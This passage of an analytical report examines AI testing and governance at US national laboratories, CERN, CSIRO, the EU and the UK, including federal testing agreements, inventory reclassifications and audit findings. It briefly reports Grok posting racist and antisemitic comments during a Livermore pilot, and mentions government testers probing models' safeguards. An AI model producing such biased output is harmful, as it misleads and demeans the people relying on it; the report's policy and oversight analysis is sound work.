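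In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and let specialists from other agencies take part. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement does not give the number of evaluations that involved a DOE laboratory.

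The centre's position was already weakening. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation. In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt has not been total.

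In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November, says staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had $10 million a year and no permanent head.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold findings that embarrass AI companies. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen. A laboratory that found a dangerous capability might warn senior officials faster than before, but scientists elsewhere would be less likely to hear about it or to check whether the test was sound.

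### DOE's position in late 2026

The newest federal arrangements give DOE's laboratories little formal part in testing companies' models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the process, in consultation with NIST and two White House officials. The NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". DOE is not on the list, although nothing in Lennett's account would prevent those agencies from asking a laboratory for help.

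The process concerns cyberattacks, so nuclear and biological testing remains with the taskforce and under individual agreements with companies. The process is also difficult for outsiders to examine. The administration agreed in September to release documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, but later declined to produce key ones on its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

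The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September relies on the companies. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. These commitments do not mention national laboratories. An audit firm without clearances could not properly assess nuclear weapons risks, so it might need a laboratory's help, but nobody has announced such an arrangement.

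Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its named leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from DOE.

In October 2026, DOE announced 18 more Genesis Mission awards under its "Super Intelligence" programme, 12 of them for second-phase projects. The awards are for using AI in science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and the announcement does not give laboratories any authority over companies' models. The programme is easy to mistake for a testing programme because it shares a name with the federal centre.

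### Can a laboratory stop a release?

A laboratory cannot block or delay a company's model on its own authority. Companies take part in tests voluntarily, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* emphasises that the June executive order, by its own terms, cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or clearance. If testers find a serious danger, they can tell the company and other parts of the government, which then decide whether to act.

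The government can act without such a finding, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The federal testing centre seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes mainly to a struggle among people close to the president. There is also no public evidence that a DOE laboratory's test influenced the decision.

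Testers may still have delayed releases informally. A company that receives a worrying report a week before a launch could postpone the launch or change the product without telling anyone why, and this would leave no public trace. The centre says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that the British government's testers found, and none from the American centre. This suggests that the American tests had less effect on these models, although companies might not be free to mention findings from classified work.

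A laboratory has more control as a customer than as a tester, because its security official can refuse to authorise a model for staff use. Refusal protects the laboratory but does not prevent the model's release to others.

### Proposals to put testing into law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make DOE testing compulsory for the most powerful models. It would create an evaluation programme at DOE and require developers of these models to take part and to hand over information on request, including the models' code and weights. Developers that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. It is unclear whether the bill made any progress in 2026.

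As introduced, the bill would make release depend on taking part in the programme rather than on passing a test. A developer could therefore cooperate fully, receive a bad result and still release the model, unless another law stopped it. DOE would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include stricter powers.

DOE has advantages for this work, including cleared staff, classified networks and supercomputers large enough to run the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* instead proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre. It argues that no existing federal institution has the necessary mix of flexibility, scale and technical depth. The government would fund the centre and an outside organisation would run it, much as contractors run most DOE laboratories.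 The new centre could relieve the shortage of money and staff at the present testing centre, but it would take years to build expertise in nuclear weapons and would probably still have to borrow it from the NNSA.

The main objection to giving DOE the job is that it would be judging its own partners. DOE leads the Genesis Mission, which depends on models and computing power from several of the companies DOE would test. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split up the commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A law on AI could similarly have laboratories run the tests and a separate agency decide whether a company may release the model.

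## Arrangements outside the United States

DOE's generative AI policy does not cover research, but CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, apply their AI rules to research as well as office work. Neither organization describes a step at which someone must approve every project, so they rely largely on scientists and their managers to apply the rules to research themselves.

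### CERN's common principles

CERN has used AI since the 1980s but had no common strategy for it in April 2025, when it set up a steering committee to write one. Pierini reports in *Towards a CERN AI Strategy* that a workshop on the scientific part of the strategy drew 160 submissions from researchers and users. According to Mnich, a CERN director, the directors then approved a strategy that includes general principles for using AI.

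The nine principles that CERN published apply to its personnel and to "anyone using CERN computing facilities". Many scientists who use CERN's data work for universities in other countries, and a rule for employees alone would miss them. DOE's policy has this problem with contractor staff. CERN avoids most of it by also covering anyone who uses its computers, although a physicist who analyses CERN data on a university's own machines might still not be covered.

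One principle limits AI at CERN to non-military purposes. It does not prevent armies from using software that CERN has published, and CERN prefers to publish its software openly.

Another principle requires a human to assess and validate AI outputs "consistently and critically". A person can easily do this for a translated letter, but CERN is adding AI to the systems that decide which particle collisions to keep, and people cannot check every one of those decisions. Bunches of protons cross in the Large Hadron Collider up to 40 million times a second, and the detectors have to discard almost all of the data immediately. People can test the software beforehand on collisions they already understand, and check samples later, but they cannot recover a rare event it discarded.

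In its *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, CERN calls its approach to governance "freedom in a framework". CERN's *AI Programme Committee* divides the work as follows:

1. Departments and experiments choose how to use AI in their own fields and remain responsible for it.
2. The AI Programme Committee reviews projects and central investments to see whether they fit the strategy. It can only make recommendations.
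3. A steering committee of department heads, with the chief information officer in the chair, decides on large commitments of resources and major changes to the strategy.
4. CERN's management approves the priorities and the overall budget, and reviews progress every year.

All eight listed members of CERN's AI Programme Committee, which reviews AI projects, work in CERN departments, and the committee's minutes are behind a login. Outsiders have more influence inside the experiments, which are collaborations between many universities and institutes. That gives them a say in the science, but it doesn't put an independent member on the committee.

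CERN's rules are stricter for systems that are critical to safety or to running the laboratory. These systems need strict validation, human oversight and a clear route for reporting problems, and their failure modes must be known. CERN tolerates failure in experimental work if the team contains it and learns from it, but not if it compromises safety or scientific integrity. This division is sensible and matches the level of danger more closely than DOE's research exclusion does. However, the strategy does not assign anyone to decide which systems are safety-critical, so a department could avoid the extra work by classifying its own system as experimental.

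Some of these details may be in CERN's *AI Implementation Plan*, but in June 2026 its web page was marked "Coming soon". In Kahle's interview *Q&A with CERN's Chief Information Officer (CIO)*, Enrica Porcari also described the governance as still being put in place.

CERN's management has more leverage through funding than through the principles. Managers can postpone, shrink or end AI projects that do not fit the laboratory's priorities, and they may turn down a project even if someone else would pay for it. The power to refuse could matter with large donors. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave CERN $48 million for AI tools to analyse collider data, according to *Ex-Google CEO pours cash into famous European physics lab* (Li, 2024).

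Companies also supply and help build CERN's AI. In October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral AI announced that they would develop Flare, a model for collider physics trained on billions of simulated collisions. Flare would replace some of the specialised algorithms that reconstruct and identify particles, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners signed a statement of intent and gave no budget or timetable.

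CERN now uses several tools for each step between raw data and a picture of a collision. Replacing many of them with one model carries a technical risk, because physicists would lose some of the chances to notice that two tools disagree. Flare could also learn mistakes in the simulations. CERN can look for both problems by running the old algorithms alongside Flare on real collisions for a while. A separate concern is dependence on the company. Staff had already told Porcari's office that they worried about relying on outside tools, and her office is working on a common approach to vendor risk.

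### CSIRO's voluntary commitment

At its launch in 2024, the Australian government's AI policy bound non-corporate government bodies and only encouraged corporate ones to follow it, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. CSIRO is a corporate body, legally separate from the government, but it adopted the policy anyway, according to its November 2025 statement *Our Commitment*. An American laboratory could do the same with DOE's policy by writing the policy's requirements into its own rules.

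CSIRO's Chief Digital Officer is accountable for its use of AI, and a Data and AI Governance Committee oversees it. Research with human subjects also goes to an ethics committee, which should include people from outside the institution under Australia's national rules. CSIRO's statement on its AI use does not specify who approves an ordinary AI project or whether the governance committee can stop one.

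Much of the system was unfinished when CSIRO described it. The agency was still introducing a procedure for responsible use, a training module and a register of AI uses, and it promised regular internal reviews of every AI system's accuracy and intended effects. In a 2025 job advertisement, *AI Governance Officer*, it sought someone to help develop ways to assess the performance and fairness of AI systems. By then its scientists had been using machine learning for years. A June 2026 copy of CSIRO's statement (2025) still had its original date, so it is unclear how much of this now exists.

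The public may never see an Australian agency's register of AI uses, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires agencies to describe their use of AI in general terms but does not require them to list individual uses.

| Question | CERN | CSIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an AI use? | Departments and experiments; department heads decide on large commitments | Not specified; the Chief Digital Officer is accountable |
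| Do the rules cover research? | Yes | Yes |
| Do outsiders take part? | In the experiments, but none listed on the AI committee | On the ethics committee for human subjects; the statement mentions no others |
| What do companies do? | Supply tools and, in Mistral's case, plan a joint model | Not covered in the statement |
| What is public? | Strategy, principles and committee members, but not minutes | General statement, with no promise to publish the register or reviews |

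Neither CERN's strategy nor CSIRO's statement reports an evaluation of these arrangements. CERN intends to judge operational AI by uptime, energy, costs, staff efficiency and continued trust in safety. Most of these criteria measure whether AI is useful. To find out whether the governance works, CERN would also need to count systems that failed validation, projects that changed after review, and errors that nobody noticed until the system was in use.

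### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

CERN sets its own rules because it is an international organisation and EU law does not bind it. Unless an exemption applies, a government laboratory in Germany or France must follow the EU's AI Act, which sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest uses of AI.

Two exemptions in the EU AI Act matter to laboratories. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

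Four cases show how the exemptions might work:

- **A model built to find battery materials.** If the laboratory built it only for research and only its scientists use it, the Act does not apply.
- **A commercial chatbot.** The company built it for general use, so it stays within the Act even when a scientist uses it for research. Using it to write code would add few duties for the laboratory, because most fall on the company.
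- **The battery model after a sale.** Once the laboratory supplies it to a manufacturer for commercial use, the exemption ends. The duties then depend on what the manufacturer does with it.
- **A diagnostic model in a hospital.** A trial that influences the care of real patients would probably count as real-world testing. Technical checks with no clinical purpose may still count as development, according to *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*.

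The chatbot shows the main difference from the American approach. DOE's exclusion depends on what a person is doing, so it can cover any generative AI tool used for research, whereas the European exclusion depends on why the tool was built. The word "sole" also makes it harder to start using a research tool in daily operations, since a single other purpose could bring the tool under the Act.

In practice, a laboratory judges for itself whether it qualifies for the EU AI Act's research exemptions, and it does not have to register an exempt system. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes hypothetical ways to abuse the exemptions, such as running a model outside Europe, splitting it across several systems, or adding live data to a supposedly simulated test. Researchers and companies have asked the European Commission for clearer guidance, especially on pre-clinical research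 and product development, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It is unclear whether the Commission has issued that guidance.

Like DOE's exclusion, the AI Act's research exemption applies regardless of how dangerous the research is. A model that designs toxins could qualify if its developers built it only for science. The Act's preamble says all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law, according to the AI Act Explorer, but it does not specify reviewers or procedures. The Act also excludes systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. Weapons laboratories in Europe therefore need separate rules, much as American ones do.

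### What the Commission leaves to institutions

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* give non-binding advice to researchers, research organisations and funders. The third version came out in May 2026.

Under the guidelines, researchers should take responsibility for their results, keep unpublished work out of external tools unless they have assurances about its reuse, avoid substantial use of AI in peer review, and disclose any substantial use in their own work. In the guidelines' examples, interpreting data, reviewing literature or developing hypotheses may count as substantial, but correcting the language of a paper does not. PNNL's proposed screening questions would be easier to answer with examples like these.

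The guidelines cite evidence that readers may give a text a lower score when they know that AI helped to write it. The Commission therefore wants institutions and funders to let people disclose AI use without penalty. A funder could test whether disclosure lowers scores by having reviewers score the same application with and without it.

Research organisations should provide training, track how staff use generative AI, and publish any exceptions they make to the guidelines. Where possible, they should host AI tools themselves or use cloud tools they control, so that scientists can enter data safely. Argonne and PNNL had already tried this with their chatbots. CERN also relies on advice to individuals. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns staff that chatbots usually store conversations and tells them to share personal data only when necessary.

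The guidelines do not specify who should approve a risky project, how to check that staff disclose their use of AI, or what to do when they don't. They recommend that organisations guard against misuse but do not propose a review board. This flexibility suits a small institute that uses AI mainly for writing. It suits a laboratory with robots and pathogens less well, because such a laboratory could follow every recommendation without assessing whether its models were dangerous.

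Molin, Schindler and Biegelbauer describe how the Austrian Institute of Technology has used open, interdisciplinary groups to build expertise in AI. They stress the need for a clear mandate, early involvement of staff and attention to ethics from the start. All three work at the institute, so this is an insider account of what helped.

CSIRO says that qualified staff review AI outputs in all its work, and it calls this human-in-the-loop governance. The Commission's background material uses that term for control in which a person intervenes in every decision, which the Commission warns is often "neither possible nor desirable". The material also describes human-on-the-loop control, where people help design the system and monitor it, and human-in-command, where people decide whether to use the system at all. For a model that sorts millions of measurements, CSIRO probably means monitoring and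 spot checks. If so, it should say how many outputs people check and how they choose which ones to check.

### The UK's separate testing institute

Britain created the AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023 to test companies' most advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the United States, by contrast, a federal centre coordinates testing with DOE's laboratories and other agencies.

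Britain created a new institute to study AI instead of giving the job to an existing laboratory. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has specialists in chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down, and AWE makes the country's nuclear warheads, but neither was set up to study chatbots, and both do much of their work in secret. The new institute hired its own AI researchers, and the government announced in 2025 that the institute would also work with the defence laboratory.

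Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, often before release. Its researchers test what a model can do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and try to get around its safeguards. The institute tells the company what it found and publishes some of the results. Like an American national laboratory, it cannot block a release.

An institute separate from the national laboratories does not have to fit testing around a weapons programme or a supercomputer's schedule, and the same team can test one model after another and learn from each. It can also publish more easily than a weapons laboratory. In late 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, while Los Alamos's public summary of its biology study with OpenAI contained no success rates.

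The institute also avoids the conflict of interest a laboratory has when it tests a model its own scientists rely on. But it is not free of conflicts, because the department that runs it also promotes AI in the British economy. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services and the wider economy. Officials who want a company to invest in Britain may not welcome a damaging test report about its models.

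The main drawback is that the institute is separate from the laboratories where dangerous work happens. It can hire a biologist, but it cannot quickly build a high-security laboratory or acquire decades of classified nuclear knowledge. It has to rely on bodies such as Porton Down and AWE for these, and their staff have other priorities. Britain also has to pay for another set of managers, secure computers and security clearances. The institute concentrates on companies' models and does not review how public laboratories use AI in their own experiments, so those laboratories still need their own safeguards.

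Transformer noticed that companies' safety documents credit British testers but not the American centre, which is the best sign that the British approach has influence. This is weak evidence for having a separate institute, because the American centre is also separate from the laboratories. Funding may explain more of the difference. The taskforce that grew into the British institute started with £100 million, more than ten times the American centre's yearly budget.

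## What inventories, audits and incidents show

Most US agencies have to publish a register of their AI uses every year, while Australian agencies can keep theirs private. The Department of Energy's register, the AI use case inventory, is the main public record of the AI tools at its laboratories. Its entries are reported by the tools' owners. Government auditors are more independent, but they have looked mainly at cybersecurity.

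### How a use gets into the inventory

In its compliance plan, the Department of Energy describes how it collects the entries:

1. The chief information officer's staff ask every part of the department for its AI uses, and explain the requirements in webinars and office hours.
2. Each part enters its uses in an online tool, which carries over last year's entries and checks for errors.
3. Officials in that part approve the list.
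4. Headquarters staff verify the entries.
5. DOE sends the inventory to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publishes the entries it may release.

Headquarters can catch missing or contradictory answers. A tool that nobody entered is much harder to catch, and the plan does not describe how headquarters would look for one.

KPMG found a related weakness when it audited DOE's IT governance for the department's Inspector General. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026) reports that DOE needed to better verify that responses to its data requests were complete and accurate. The public summary does not mention the AI inventory, but DOE collects the inventory through this kind of request. The finding therefore gives reason to doubt the plan's claim that DOE has "proven processes and tools" for producing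 a complete list.

Much of a laboratory's AI does not have to be listed in an agency inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies must list a research use only if its purpose is to develop an application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations. The recipe software at Berkeley's A-Lab, for example, would probably not have to be listed.

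Agencies may also report 20 everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents and writing code. The Department of Energy's online *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* lists these uses in a separate spreadsheet with estimated numbers of licences. A licence count shows roughly how many people could use a tool, but not what they do with it. Using AI to write a script that draws a chart and using it to write a program that checks safety instruments could both come under "Generating code using AI", unless someone classifies the second as high-impact.

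The inventories have nine fields on safeguards such as testing, impact assessments, independent review and appeals, but OMB requires answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A blank field for a pilot or an ordinary chatbot therefore doesn't break a reporting rule, nor does it show whether the laboratory tested the tool.

### What the 2025 inventory contains

DOE reported 340 AI uses for 2025, the fourth-highest number of any agency, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts DOE's increase at 330% in a year, which implies about 79 uses in 2024. But a longer list may only reflect better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mostly because the agency began including research and development. DOE gave a similar explanation when its list grew in 2023.

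*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, from AI Analytics, lists 340 AI uses at DOE, of which 29 were high-impact (8.5%), compared with 445 of 3,611 across the government (12.3%). AI Analytics took these counts from OMB's combined file and last rebuilt them in August 2026. Each entry counts once, however many people use the tool, and counts as high-impact only if the agency labeled it that way. The high-impact count excludes 110 uses across the government that OMB presumes to be high-impact but agencies decided were not. AI Analytics gives totals for each department, not for each laboratory.

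FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified only two of DOE's high-impact uses as deployed, both at Oak Ridge. If that count and the total of 29 are both right, at least 27 were plans, pilots or retired tools, so DOE did not have to report safeguards for them.

This makes it hard to tell how often DOE's teams complete their tests. Across the government, agencies reported finished testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and a finished impact assessment for 37. They gave no answer for about 71% of the uses, though many of those blanks may belong to tools that were not yet deployed. AI Analytics's figures count uses, although it summarises them as seven in ten agencies saying nothing about safeguards. DOE's testing completion rate could be higher or lower than the government-wide rate.

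An inventory entry is mostly evidence for the first of the four levels. It shows that a tool exists, and sometimes that its owner claims to have a safeguard. FedScoop's reporters traced several entries to particular places:

| Entry | Place | Stage | High-impact? | Safeguards listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio | Oak Ridge | Deployed | Yes, until DOE changed the label in April 2026 | Not required after the change |
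| Search tool for lessons learned | Los Alamos | Deployed | No | Fields completed, with independent review waived |
| Grok | Livermore | Pilot | Not reported | Testing and impact assessment in progress |
| Dataminr | NNSA sites and other DOE locations | Deployed | Probably not | None |

The inventory also lists pilots of Anthropic's Claude for coding at Idaho, Livermore and PNNL, according to FedScoop.

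### The April 2026 deadline

DOE reclassified its two deployed high-impact AI uses as "not high-impact" in the inventory it posted in the month that high-impact safeguards were due, which exempted them from those safeguards. FedScoop reports one DOE waiver and no discontinued DOE uses. DOE did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

The new labels may be correct, and Oak Ridge may have been too cautious at first. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and people do not normally use a draft email as the principal basis for a serious decision. The case is less clear for Copilot Studio, which people use to build AI agents. An agent that sorts meeting notes would not be high-impact, but one that decides how to handle toxic chemicals might be, and a single inventory entry could cover both.

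The timing is somewhat suspicious, because DOE removed the labels the same month they began to create work. A short published explanation would help outsiders tell whether DOE was correcting a mistake or avoiding that work. Outsiders also have trouble following such changes because OMB lets agencies remove each use's identification number from the public version.

The Department of Veterans Affairs responded differently. It completed the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. If staff stopped using those four tools, the deadline changed what projects did, which is the third level of evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency, like DOE, removed a high-impact label, in its case from a records system.

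Some experts blame the definition of high-impact AI. Many agencies cited its "principal basis" test when they decided that a presumed high-impact use was exempt. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more tools. For example, a manager who asked a chatbot to summarise one of ten documents before a decision might have to arrange an independent review of it.

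DOE's waiver covers a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned. According to the entry's field for independent review, the Chief AI Officer "has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB". This is some evidence for the second level, that people follow the rules, because an official apparently made a decision and reported it as the memorandum requires.

The entry is odd, however, because DOE also classes the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that class need no waiver. DOE may have changed the label after granting the waiver, or the laboratory may have filled in the fields as a precaution. The reason for the waiver matters more than this inconsistency, because a search tool could miss an important document without its developers noticing, and an independent reviewer might catch the omission. If staff use the tool to plan hazardous work, a missed accident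 report could be dangerous. FedScoop's account does not include the justification that DOE must publish.

### Grok at Livermore

Livermore began piloting xAI's Grok at the end of June 2025. Staff have used the chatbot to answer general questions, summarise information and create documents. DOE's inventory, published seven months later, still listed "pre-deployment" testing and the impact assessment as in progress, FedScoop reported.

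The pilot probably did not break the federal rules for high-impact AI. Their safeguards applied only if DOE labelled the pilot high-impact, and FedScoop does not report whether it did. Even if it did, the deadline for the safeguards was still more than two months away, and the Chief AI Officer can exempt a limited pilot. The conclusion would change if the pilot was high-impact and continued after April without the safeguards or an exemption.

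The delay still matters for safety. In July 2025, within weeks of the pilot's start, Grok posted racist and antisemitic comments online. More than 30 advocacy groups later asked OMB to ban it from federal agencies. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, one of the groups, warned that Grok's biases could affect the summaries it writes for agencies. FedScoop reports no such problem at Livermore, and bias is less likely in a summary of a physics paper than in a summary of a news story. But staff had already relied on the chatbot for months, and testing before deployment is meant to find a tool's faults before anyone relies on it.

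Livermore could have tested the tool for its three listed purposes fairly quickly. For example, it could have given Grok 100 documents that experts had already summarised and counted the false or slanted statements in Grok's summaries. This would have been more informative than an entry that was still "in progress", though it would not have covered every use.

### Dataminr and emergency reporting

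A Dataminr tool has supplied DOE with information about incidents around NNSA sites and other DOE locations since January 2025. According to the inventory entry cited in FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, DOE uses the tool "in place of a large team" that would otherwise have to develop such a service. The entry lists no measures to reduce risk, and DOE did not comment.

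The tool was probably not labelled high-impact, because it was deployed and the only two deployed uses with that label were at Oak Ridge. In that case, DOE did not have to complete the fields on safeguards, and the blank fields are not evidence of a violation or of missing safeguards. Emergency staff may check every alert against other sources even if the inventory does not mention it.

The label itself is more debatable, because an emergency at a weapons laboratory could affect both human safety and critical infrastructure. DOE could reply that the tool only informs people, who decide what to do. That is a good answer for false alarms, which a person can check. It is weaker when the tool misses a fire near a laboratory, because nobody then knows there is a decision to make, and so the "principal basis" test fits this kind of failure badly.

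DOE could measure the risk by giving the tool the public information available during past incidents near its sites, then checking how many it detected and how quickly. Dia Adams of The AI Table, a think tank, recommends testing such models under rare conditions, which is especially important here because serious emergencies are rare. Without such a test, the entry shows only that DOE uses the tool and expects it to save time.

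### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's clearest findings concern cybersecurity at contractor-run sites. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), a yearly overview based on completed and ongoing work, reports that various contractors still measured their security against outdated requirements. Officials often said they had little or no money to meet the new ones. Some sites followed the DOE office that oversees them but not the department's chief information officer, and some resisted the officer's efforts, calling them "unfunded mandates".

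This evidence about the second level is unfavourable, because the requirements exist but some sites do not follow the current versions. A laboratory's security official may therefore approve new AI tools against the old requirements. The overview does not give the number of these sites or name an AI tool that caused a problem.

On AI, the Inspector General's office recommended a "comprehensive governance framework" with common standards. Part of this advice was already out of date when the overview came out in December 2025. The overview quotes an official who said that DOE was still developing its AI strategy and compliance plan, but DOE had published the plan in October, and the overview discusses the 2025 strategy elsewhere. The overview does not examine whether the controls at any laboratory work.

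The same document reports that DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. It does not break this figure down by job, so the effect on AI oversight is uncertain. But federal employees check the laboratories' inventory entries and oversee their contracts, so a smaller staff will have less time to question what a contractor reports.

KPMG's audit went further into the causes and found outdated contracts and policies, an unfinished programme for monitoring risk, and no complete list of DOE's information systems. Without that list, DOE can hardly be sure that it knows about all its AI tools. KPMG made 11 recommendations, including putting current federal requirements into contracts more quickly and verifying the answers to data requests. DOE agreed with all of them and planned corrective action, but it is unclear whether it has completed any.

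The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) concluded that the department, including the NNSA, had acted on some earlier weaknesses. This is modest evidence that audits change what DOE does. But the next round of reviews still found weaknesses and led to another letter from the same office, *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026).

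In December 2024, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2024) examined what was helping or preventing the use of AI in DOE's intelligence work, as Congress had required. According to *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence* (Smith, 2024), the office recommended attention to funding, AI training for officials and procedures for reporting to Congress. These steps would mainly help DOE adopt AI. Training could also make its use safer, but the recommendations Smith describes do not include testing models for errors.

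In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, including DOE. For part of the review, GAO used 11 agencies' own inventories. This was a practical way to compare agencies, but it would miss any tool that DOE had left out of its inventory.

### Why few incident reports prove little

Records of accidents, leaks and near misses would be the most direct evidence on the fourth level, whether safeguards prevent harm. The AI inventory is not designed to provide them, since OMB's list of fields includes none for incidents or errors. A tool that had leaked data could have the same entry as one that had worked perfectly. DOE's generative AI policy requires reports of only some incidents.

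One of the best-documented AI failures at a laboratory, the A-Lab's mistaken claims about new materials, became public because outside scientists could examine the published data and dispute the results. Outside scientists cannot check private chatbot conversations or classified simulations this way.

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

$$E = N \times d \times r \times p$$

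Here $N$ is the number of incidents that happen, $d$ is the share that somebody notices, $r$ is the share of those that staff report, and $p$ is the share of the reported ones that DOE makes public. Suppose the public hears about two incidents. There may have been only two, all of them noticed, reported and published. But there may also have been 50, if people noticed half, reported 40% of those, and DOE published 20% of the reports:

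$$50 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 2$$

Good controls, such as a private chatbot or a temperature limit on a furnace, would keep $N$ small, so a low number of reports could mean the controls are working.

Weak detection and reporting would make $d$ and $r$ small. For instance, Argonne could easily miss a leak through Argo, which kept no text. Employees may also hesitate to report their own mistakes, or not realise that a wrong answer counts as an incident.

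The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the NNSA had set no performance indicators to measure the success of its $90 million Safety, Analytics, Forecasting, Evaluation, and Reporting system, and no criteria for deciding whether the system met users' needs. The finding does not concern AI, but a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents could have the same problem.

Secrecy would make $p$ small. The DOE Office of Inspector General released only highlights of KPMG's audit because the full version contained controlled unclassified information. Withholding the description of a weakness that DOE has not yet fixed is reasonable, since an attacker could use it. At the weapons laboratories, even the purpose of an AI tool may be classified.

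Publishing totals would be much less risky than publishing details, and OMB already requires totals for waivers. An agency that keeps AI uses out of its public inventory must still publish how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. DOE could similarly publish how many AI incidents and near misses occur each year, and how many led a laboratory to change or stop a project. The total might rise at first as staff learned what to report, which would make the laboratories look less safe while DOE was learning more about its risks.
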